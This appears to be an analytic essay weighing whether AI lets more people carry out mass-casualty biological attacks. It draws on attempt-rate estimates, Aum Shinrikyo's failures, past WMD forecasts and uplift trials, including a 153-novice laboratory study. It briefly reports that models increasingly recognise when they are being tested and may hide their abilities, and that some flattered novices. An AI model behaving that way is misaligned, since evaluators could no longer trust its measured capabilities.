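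A single annual rate may not describe the risk well, because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and individuals who were inspired by a group but had no connection to it carried out about half of them. Heavy news coverage of a new virus could raise the rate for everyone at once. However, COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, though lone attackers may react differently.

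### Are skilled people less likely to try?

Amodei's suggestion that ability and motive are negatively correlated seems to conflict with Righetti's table, in which the most skilled group attempts attacks at the highest rate. Righetti argues that the rate is higher because biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and because people are more willing to spend months on a project they expect to succeed. Someone who expects a year of work to give a 1 per cent chance of a working weapon has less reason to begin than someone who expects three months of work to give a 20 per cent chance.

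The two views are compatible because Amodei is writing about the wish to kill, while Righetti is estimating how many people try one particular method. Biologists could be less murderous than average, yet the few murderous ones could be much more likely to think of using a virus. If so, the rate of attempts among unskilled people is low today partly because they lack the skill, and it would rise if AI supplied it. Righetti allows for only a modest rise. In his scenario where AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, the rates double for STEM graduates and for others but stay the same for PhDs.

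At the present rate, 20 million STEM graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year, most of them hopeless. Doubling the rate would give 1.2 attempts. If AI raised the graduates to the rate Righetti gives for PhDs, they would make six a year, and the number would be higher still if, as Amodei fears, loners are more murderous than scientists. Nobody has data that could decide between these possibilities. Righetti's figures offer a slight hint, since they put the average IQ of serial killers at 94.5, against an American average of 98, but the gap is small and IQ is a poor measure of the ability to run a laboratory.

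The behaviour of trained biologists is better evidence, because many of them already have much of the skill that AI might give to others. Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon.

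Biologists' clean record counts against the high estimates but can't distinguish a low rate from a very low one. If there had been 150,000 wet-lab PhDs throughout the past 30 years, Righetti's rate of 0.3 per million a year would predict 1.35 attempts in the whole period, with a 26 per cent chance of none, so a clean record would be unsurprising. At the top of his interval, 3 per million, the expected number would be more than 13, and a clean record would be almost impossible unless the attempts had stayed secret.

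Most of the experts Transformer interviewed still worry more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A disgruntled virologist with AI help is more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to cause harm. On that view, Amodei's correlation matters less, because the danger comes from the few people who already have the skill and the motive.

### Why a killer might choose something else

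Amodei says the best objection to his argument, and one he has rarely seen anyone make, is that even if AI made a biological attack feasible, the people able to carry it out might not want to. The disease could infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at particular victims, and an attack wouldn't satisfy military-style fantasies. It might also take months of work, and most disturbed individuals don't have the patience.

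Terrorism research supports much of this. Many terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bombing or an assassination gets it more easily. In the Global Terrorism Database, only about a quarter of attacks in Europe and 11 per cent of those in the United States killed anyone. Righetti takes these figures as a sign of poor planning, assuming that most attackers meant to kill, but it could equally be that many didn't. Ackerman and Pinson (2013), whom he cites, found that lone actors typically choose simpler plots than groups do.

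A contagious agent also endangers the attacker's own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. This restraint may be weaker in someone who acts alone and has fewer allies to protect, and it is absent in people who want everyone to die. Torres (2018) studies such motives, describing 15 cases and finding online communities that openly discuss pathogens and accept the collateral deaths. Righetti, who uses this study, regards only about three of the 15 as close to the kind of person whose numbers he is estimating. From these he infers that between 0.5 and three people with STEM degrees would attempt an epidemic in a generation if it were feasible. The known cases show that some people do have omnicidal motives, but there are too few cases to support a reliable rate.

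Righetti estimates how many attackers would keep going after the first month. He assumes that 32 per cent would still be working after three months, 16 per cent after six, 8 per cent after a year and 4 per cent after two years. His evidence includes past bomb plots and biological crimes, in which between 5 and 45 per cent of plotters seem to have kept going for a year. The surveyed experts and forecasters expected about 5 per cent. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

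Some attackers are more patient than this suggests. Smith and colleagues (2015), also cited by Righetti, found that lone-wolf terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act. It is unclear how much they did in that time, so many may have been slow rather than determined.

AI could also make impatience less of a protection, without changing anyone's motives. By Righetti's figures, a tool that reduced a year of work to three months would raise the share of attackers who persist long enough to finish from 8 to 32 per cent. A more reliable tool might also stop people from giving up after early failures. Motive and ability are therefore not fully separate premises, because how many people persist depends partly on how hard the task is.

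### A motive that has to appear only once

Amodei replies to the objection that the motives of disturbed loners can change for any reason or none. He adds that ideological terrorists will spend the time an attack requires, as the September 11 hijackers did, even though al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of that plan because of its scale and complexity. Future advances in biology might also allow more selective attacks, which would remove one of the deterrents. The wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once", he writes, even if it is extremely rare.

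The reply works against anyone who would treat the absence of motive as a safeguard. No institution maintains it, and nobody would necessarily notice if it weakened. But it doesn't show that the motive is common, or that it will combine with ability soon. How long the world would wait for that one occasion depends on the rate of attempt and on the number of capable people, which are the quantities in dispute. The next table gives the average time between attempts by capable people at three of the rates above:

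| Attempts per person per year | 100,000 capable people | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (appendix) | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 0.03 per million (STEM graduates) | 330 years | 33 years | 4 months |
| 0.3 per million (wet-lab PhDs) | 33 years | 3.3 years | 12 days |

"Once" could mean next week or some time in the next ten thousand years. The rarity of the motive is strong protection while few people are capable of an attack. If 100 million people are capable, that protection is weak even at the lowest of the three rates. An attacker can also fail or get caught before causing a catastrophe. Amodei's forecast is more cautious than his slogan. He would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become widely possible, and he describes a serious risk that builds up over a few years.

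### What AI companies can see

AI companies can observe some attempts at misuse directly. In January 2026, Amodei reported that attackers had already used language models, but not for biological attacks. The serious cases he describes are cyberattacks, some of them large and some carried out for state-sponsored espionage, and he notes that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. However, Righetti mentions that followers of some extremist ideologies that might justify causing an epidemic have experimented with AI.

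A company's count of weapons-related cases would be a poor measure of how many people intend harm, even if it were complete for its own service. It would miss people who use open-weight models, disguise their purpose or never ask an AI for help. It would also include harmless users, such as students, novelists and safety testers.

An invented example shows how the second error can distort the count. Suppose that a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning mass murder, and that its monitoring system flags half of the planners and one in 100,000 of everyone else. The company would then have about 1,005 flagged accounts, of which five belonged to planners. Counting every flagged account as a planner would overstate their number about a hundredfold. Counting only confirmed planners would miss half of them, and it is difficult to confirm that someone is a planner when the only evidence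 is a conversation.

Anthropic acknowledges in the safety documentation for its model Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Transformer, that it has a "limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it lacks access to restricted information. Batalis points out that cybersecurity researchers can learn from a huge number of successful and failed attacks, while there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological ones. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has held attackers back. Righetti suggests that government agencies may be able to reduce the uncertainty, since they have information about plots that never became public.

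## What do past attempts and past warnings show?

No lone attacker or terrorist group is known to have killed anything like 100,000 people in one attack. Sceptics read this as evidence that such attacks are much harder to carry out than the argument assumes, or that far fewer people want to carry them out. Their strongest example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had the money, the scientists and the wish to kill on a huge scale, but still killed far fewer than 100,000 people.

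### Aum Shinrikyo

The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his co-authors interviewed senior members of the cult in prison, some of them on death row. Bleek, who took part in the early stages of that research, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

The cult grew out of a mid-1980s Tokyo yoga studio. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally taught that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen or so properties in Japan. Some of its plans were fantasies, such as a machine to cause earthquakes, but its work on biological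 and chemical weapons had a real scientific basis.

Aum seriously pursued two biological agents, botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1990 its members drove trucks past two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group, spraying a liquid they believed to be deadly. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police didn't notice. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The anthrax attacks of 1993 may have killed some birds and pets, but Bleek knows of no human victims.

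The cult most likely failed because it never obtained a dangerous form of either organism. Bleek thinks that even with the right organism, Aum would have struggled to grow it, would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and would have spread it too crudely to make many other people ill. The head of the biological programme had trained as a virologist, but both agents come from bacteria. At the launch of his study, Danzig said that such work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). This is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily pass on in writing.

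Poor organisation added to the cult's problems. Senior members ran the weapons projects themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The Japanese police were very slow to pursue the cult, but even unrelated police work disrupted it. When officers arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

Aum's chemists did better than its biologists. Danzig said that, unlike with bacteria, someone with the right training can make chemical weapons by following a recipe. Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, while Fox News puts the injured at more than 6,000. Global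 Security Newswire gives 20 deaths for the two attacks together. Danzig and colleagues judge that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. The cult's main production plant was out of service after an accident the previous summer, so luck probably kept the death toll down.

Asahara concluded from the biological failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Some sceptics also see the failures as a reason to doubt such warnings, though they don't suspect a trick. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, an article about misinformation on the case, stresses that the cult "utterly and totally failed" after spending a good deal of time and money. The article's readers may reasonably doubt that someone acting alone could kill a city's population with biological weapons when an organisation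 with millions of dollars couldn't make one person ill with them.

Bleek is more cautious. He attributes the cult's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and thinks later groups may be less inept. Danzig was struck by how often the cult returned to biological weapons after failing, and compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. Both men warn against treating failure as proof that such groups can't succeed. But the roulette comparison assumes that some of them would succeed, and we can't tell from a single unusual cult how many would.

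### Al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters

Al-Qaeda also spent several years trying to acquire the knowledge and means to make biological agents, as American investigators learned after the invasion of Afghanistan, but no biological attack followed. Its leaders wanted mass casualties, but they were less attached to any particular weapon than Asahara was, and the group killed far more people with methods it already understood. It also lost its safe base in the invasion. The group was therefore limited by skill and time, and by its preference for methods that worked. It is hard to say which mattered most, because we can't tell whether a group that gave up early would have succeeded if it had persisted.

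Anthrax letters posted to news organisations and the US Congress in 2001 killed five people. Bleek counts the letters and Aum's programme as the only two known efforts by non-state actors to make and spread a biological agent through the air. If the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins sent the letters, as appears likely, the attacker had years of professional training and access to a good laboratory, so lack of skill can't explain the low death toll. The choice of individual recipients suggests that the attacker didn't want to kill as many people as possible.

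The Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon, had an even more limited aim in 1984. They made 751 people ill to influence a local election, and nobody died.

| Case | Deaths | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aum's biological attacks, 1990–93 | None known | Skill, then organisation |
| Aum's sarin attacks, 1994–95 | About 20 | Organisation and luck |
| Al-Qaeda's biological work | None known | Skill and time, with a preference for other weapons |
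| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | Probably motive |

The sarin attacks are the strongest evidence for the sceptics, because Aum wanted mass death and had worked out how to make sarin. Even so, the attacks would have had to kill 5,000 times as many people to reach the scale of a nuclear attack. Sarin doesn't multiply after its release, though, so the attacks are weaker evidence about contagious agents.

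### Warnings with a deadline

After the subway attack and September 11, several public figures predicted that terrorists would soon cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reviews about 25 years of such predictions and singles out a survey by Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, as notorious. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction, usually meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

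For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), Lugar sent questions to 132 experts and received 85 replies. He asked for the probability of four kinds of attack within five and ten years, including "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". He did not ask for the combined probability of a CBRN attack, though writers often cite the survey for a 50 per cent chance of one within five years. That figure comes from his own summary, where he wrote that the combined risk was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70 per cent over ten.

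Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not reproduce either figure from the answers. The figures may have come from multiplying probabilities as if the four risks were independent. With the median answers, that method gives a combined chance of 48 per cent over five years and 67 per cent over ten. Lugar warned that the risks weren't independent and couldn't simply be compounded, so he may have meant these results as upper limits.

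Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks in the survey has occurred since 2005, but this depends on how the attacks are defined. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in several bombings in 2007, and a sarin attack on Ghouta, Syria, killed hundreds in 2013, although Western governments blamed the Syrian army for it rather than terrorists. The last column below excludes these attacks and shows how unlikely 20 years without an attack would be if the experts' average had been right in each of four successive five-year periods.

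| Type of attack | Median answer, 5 years | Average answer, 5 years | Chance of 20 quiet years at the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 49% |
| Major biological attack | 10% | 19.7% | 42% |
| Major chemical attack | 15% | 20.1% | 41% |
| Dirty bomb (radiological) | 25% | 27.1% | 28% |
| Any of the four (Lugar's summary) | – | "as high as 50%" | 6% |

Individually, the forecasts don't look bad. If the risk of a biological attack were 20 per cent every five years, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of no attack in 20 years. Booker and colleagues judge the experts' predictions poor and think most should have answered 10 per cent or less. This is partly hindsight, since someone who forecasts a 20 per cent chance expects the event not to happen. When Booker and colleagues started from the experts' answers and updated them for the absence of attacks, the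 average estimate for a nuclear attack within five years fell only from 16.4 to 12.8 per cent. They offer this calculation as an illustration, because they don't trust the survey enough to rely on it.

Lugar's combined figure was much less accurate, and so were the experts' forecasts of new nuclear states. The median expert expected two more within five years, four within ten and six within 20. Only North Korea has become a nuclear state since, testing its first bomb in 2006. This record suggests that experts, at least those Lugar chose, were generally too pessimistic.

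The survey's estimates were also not very reliable. On the ten-year risk of a dirty bomb, 21 per cent of respondents answered between 50 and 59 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the range just below and 1 per cent in the range just above. Booker and colleagues infer that many people answered 50, which can mean that they had no idea. Lugar said his survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but according to Booker and colleagues, most documents that later cited it left out this caution.

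In December 2008 the US Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism made a bolder forecast. Its report, *World at Risk*, called it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commission repeated the forecast in 2010 and added that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained at the time that more than 100 pages did not explain how the commission had arrived at the forecast.

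No attack of the kind the commission feared took place by the deadline. A very lenient judge could count the ricin letters sent to President Obama in 2013, but they killed nobody, and the commissioners plainly meant something worse. The condition about decisive action makes the forecast hard to refute, because its defenders can always credit prevention for the lack of an attack. They may be partly right, since by 2005 a programme that Lugar co-founded had helped to destroy 6,624 Soviet nuclear warheads and secure biological laboratories. But a forecast that counts as right whether or not the attack happens is little use for estimating risk.

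The third warning was a bet by the astronomer Martin Rees that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause "one million casualties in a single event" within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet 400 dollars against him in 2017. Pinker argued that an extreme kind of event that has never happened probably won't happen soon, and that if many people were eager for senseless destruction, every city would have daily bombings.

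COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. Rees wins if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, and Pinker wins if the virus passed naturally from animals to people. The online magazine UnHerd reported that the bet had expired without a settlement. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), a June 2021 article for the *New Statesman*, the two men were still discussing whether it was time to name a winner. Even a win for Rees would be little evidence about malicious users, since his wording covers accidents as well as attacks. It would support the scale premise by showing that one release can kill millions, but it would not strengthen the motive premise.

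These three tests were not independent, because the survey and the commission came from the same American security community within a few years of each other, and both were meant to make governments act. Their failure is a good reason to discount the next confident warning from similar people using similar methods, but it doesn't establish that the risk was small.

### What quiet years can rule out

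A period without attacks limits how high the yearly chance of an attack could plausibly be. If that chance is r in each of n independent years, the chance of no attacks in all n years is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−r × n) for small r, the same formula as for independent actors. A common convention is to reject any value of r that would produce n years without an attack less than 5 per cent of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate not rejected is about 3/n, which statisticians call a 95 per cent upper bound.

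The bound is about 6 per cent a year after 50 years without an event. The table uses the exact formula, which gives slightly lower figures than 3/n and still works when n is very small.

| Comparable years without an attack | Highest annual rate not excluded | Chance of an attack in the next ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |

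Half a century without a catastrophe is compatible with a nearly even chance of one in the next decade. But that chance assumes the highest rate the record doesn't rule out, and the true rate could be a thousand times lower.

Decades without an attack are good evidence against expecting one any year now, but they can hardly distinguish a serious long-term risk from a negligible one. Suppose someone initially thinks an annual risk of 5 per cent and an annual risk of one in 1,000 are equally plausible. After 50 years without an attack, the probability of the higher figure should fall from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the choice is between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the same 50 years should reduce the probability of the higher figure only from 50 to 49 per cent.

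The absence of attacks by a small group can't rule out frequent attacks by a much larger one. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people are able to create new pathogens. If that number had been constant over 20 years without an attack, the record would cover 600,000 person-years, and the upper bound would be one attack per 200,000 person-years. Among 30,000 people, that is 0.15 attacks a year. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people, the same rate per person would mean 150 attacks a year. Because this figure comes from an upper bound, it is not a forecast.

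If AI has recently changed what an untrained person can do, only the years since then are comparable to the present. Two years without a catastrophe would rule out almost nothing, as the first row of the table shows. Anyone who relies on the longer record must therefore also argue that AI hasn't changed the conditions behind it.

Counting failed attempts has the same problem of small numbers. The Maryland database that Righetti used has 13 cases in which individuals sought biological agents other than toxins, and none led to nuclear-scale harm. That record is still compatible with a 21 per cent chance of success per attempt. Nobody believes the chance was that high, but that is because people know how difficult the work is, and the count adds little to that knowledge.

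### Two readings of the same record

On the sceptical reading, the warnings overestimated how easy mass-casualty attacks are and how many people want to commit them. Aum had more resources than almost any lone wolf will ever have, but it faced several separate obstacles, so help with one of them might have changed nothing. Al-Qaeda could have persisted but mostly chose other weapons. The motive is rare, as estimates of attempt rates also indicate, and this explains much of the scarcity of attacks whether or not would-be attackers lack skill.

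The alternative reading is that lack of skill was the barrier and that AI may remove it. Aum's biological work failed because its staff lacked practical experience, while its skilled chemists made weapons that killed people. Its biologist had the wrong specialty, which he might have learned from a capable AI model. On this view, attacks have been rare because expertise was scarce, and the past record will stop being a guide once expertise is easy to get.

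Aum's history gives some support to both readings. An AI model might have recognised the cult's scientific errors, but it is less clear that it would have stopped senior members from lying to Asahara or kept the police away. A lone attacker has no colleagues to deceive him, but he would have to grow and spread the agent without help. The strength of the second reading depends on whether AI can supply practical skill as well as information.

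The anthrax letters complicate the sceptics' case. If Ivins sent them, he had the skill that Aum lacked but apparently not its wish for mass death. This fits Amodei's suggestion that skill and murderous intent rarely occur together. It also means that mass-casualty attacks have been rare partly because of this separation, which AI could weaken. Two cases are far too few to show how strong the separation has been.

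## Does AI give more people the ability?

The ability premise holds only if AI enables people to carry out attacks that they couldn't have managed with the tools they already had. Most people who doubt the argument reject this premise. Some say that would-be attackers mainly lack practical skill, which a chatbot can't pass on, and others say that AI mainly repeats what anyone can find online. AI models now answer written questions about laboratory problems better than most experts do. But in the one large laboratory trial so far, novices with AI completed the work no more often than novices who had only the internet.

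### Skill that nobody has written down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, disputes the common belief that a state or terrorist group with enough money and motivation can easily produce biological weapons. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to handling, and working with them takes specialised knowledge that few people have. She considers the lack of this knowledge the greatest barrier, but says good management and organisation also matter. Aum Shinrikyo's failures are consistent with her account.

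The objection applies to AI because language models learn mostly from text. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring and includes muscle memory and sense memory. If nobody has written a skill down, a model can't learn it even by reading the whole internet.

But tacit knowledge includes judgement as well as dexterity. A good laboratory worker can see why an experiment failed and what to change next time. A chatbot can't give anyone dexterity, but it might supply some of that judgement. A textbook gives every reader the same instructions, whereas a user can describe a failed experiment to a chatbot, or send it a photograph, get a suggested cause within seconds, and ask again if the next attempt fails.

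Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, goes further. He told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience. An AI model can hold them, so some tacit knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that is hard for humans to collect. Revill and Jefferson made a more modest version of this point earlier, arguing that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of tacit knowledge.

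A University of Virginia researcher asks in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) whether tacit knowledge is really the limiting factor, and whether AI meaningfully lowers that barrier. On this view, the useful measure is what a person can do in the lab under real constraints, which a computer test can't measure.

### Compared with what?

The second objection concerns marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that anyone who claims open-weight models are dangerous should show how much risk they add beyond that posed by closed models or older tools such as web search. Their framework has six steps: describe the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and the assumptions behind the analysis.

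Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens able to cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish by itself that the model adds risk.

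*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) extends the objection to every step between a malicious idea and the release of a biological agent. Information is usually an early step, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment, skill and a way to spread the agent. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding the right information and a one-in-1,000 chance of completing everything else, perfect information would raise the overall chance only from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. Some of the paper's co-authors work for Cohere and Mistral AI, which sell language models and could lose from strict rules, though readers can check the reasoning themselves.

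The marginal-risk objection was strongest when chatbots did little more than retrieve facts. Götting sees a stark difference between getting a complete answer to a typed question and searching for the pieces oneself, probably without success. The measured increase in risk also depends on the baseline. If each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 40 per cent over the model before it, each increase looks modest, but together they raise the chance more than fivefold. Comparing the newest model with last year's would miss most of this increase, which a comparison with the internet alone would show.

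### Quizzes and attack plans

Knowledge tests are the furthest from real work. Transformer reports that leading models were already getting near-perfect scores on common multiple-choice biology tests in 2023. SecureBio then designed a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test, with 322 troubleshooting questions meant to measure hands-on experience. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

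Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives these average scores on the test:

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Leading experts | 22% |
| Novices with AI | 28% |
| Recent AI models alone | 55–61% |

The experts' low score is a reason to be cautious about the models' high one. Virologists who answer 22 per cent of the questions correctly still run successful experiments, so the test must measure something different from competence in a laboratory. The novices beat the experts but scored only about half as high as the AI models did alone, so they failed to get or use much of the information the models could provide.

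The novices' result comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues. Scale AI, which took part, reports that novices with AI exceeded trained experts on several of the study's biology tests and consistently beat a group limited to internet search. The main finding was a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy. The essay *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose from only about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so the novices still got most answers wrong, and that all the work took place on computers.

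Attack-planning exercises come a little closer to real misuse, since the participants have to combine many pieces of information. The early ones used models that are now long out of date, and Peppin and colleagues summarise four of them:

| Study | Participants | Comparison with internet only? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9–12 students | No | Possible uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No significant uplift |
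| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

In the first study, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that AI would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine. RAND, an American think tank, corrected this by randomly assigning participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. Judges scored their plans, and the groups with AI did not score significantly higher.

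A study can miss a real effect, particularly if it is small, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule one out. In OpenAI's exercise, experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. These studies gave good reason to doubt claims about the chatbots of 2023, but they provide little evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

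### What the developers now report

AI companies have become less confident that their models don't help more people gain this ability. Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The rating covers models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Transformer reported that in December 2025 the company described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to do this.

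In its 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, Anthropic treats the threshold for known weapons as reached, but not the one for novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

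These ratings are weaker evidence for the ability premise than they may seem. A company that applies a rating as a precaution is saying that it can't rule out the capability, not that it has shown the capability exists. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their answers may not show what they can do.

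Some of the companies' own trials found large effects on written plans. In an Anthropic trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone when they planned how to reconstruct a virus. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those without it, but even the best plan was not fully workable. Google and Anthropic also asked experts to try to get dangerous help from their models. According to Transformer, the models generally sped up research for experts but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement.

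### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested novices in a physical laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten or fewer participants or were short. Luca Righetti, whose estimates of attempt rates were discussed earlier, was one of the trial's senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

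The participants had little or no laboratory experience, and 81 per cent were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some biological questions, so refusals by those classifiers can't explain the result. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI.

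The participants then worked alone, with no scientific instructions from staff, on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

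| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Pooled estimate for the three core tasks | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows no benefit from AI. The last two rows come from a statistical model that the team applied after seeing the results. Because so few people completed the core sequence, the model combines evidence from all five tasks. The best estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is 85.5 per cent.

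There were other signs of modest help. The AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier and was ahead on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, all except final completion of the DNA task. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the AI group's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). However, the team ran several comparisons, and one of them could easily reach significance by chance.

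Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Image analysis might have helped the AI group find mistakes, but 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image.

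### What nine completions can rule out

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks, fewer than expected. When the researchers planned the study, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed, or about 14 and 31 people. Experts and superforecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent, or about nine and 21 people. METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

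There were only nine completions in total, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. When successes are this rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the probability, so the trial would have missed a true doubling of the probability about two times in three.

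The result is still evidence about the size of the effect. A four-five split of the nine completions is about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the chance of completion, and about six and a half times as likely as if it triples the chance. Someone who initially thought no effect and a doubling equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at about 71 per cent. If the alternative were a tripling, the figure would be about 87 per cent.

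These results can be compared with Amodei's statement in January 2026 that AI may double or triple the likelihood of success in some areas. He was describing measurements from mid-2025, so the models were of about the same generation as those in the trial. The trial's interval for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale, the interval implies about a one-in-eight chance that AI at least doubled the likelihood of success on a typical task, and about a one-in-100 chance that it tripled it.

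Amodei could still be right if "some areas" included written planning, where Anthropic's own trials found effects of about that size, or the work of people with more training. He might also have meant the whole process, since a 1.4-fold improvement at each of three independent steps would multiply the overall chance of success by 2.7. But the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, so the trial provides no evidence that the benefits multiplied in this way.

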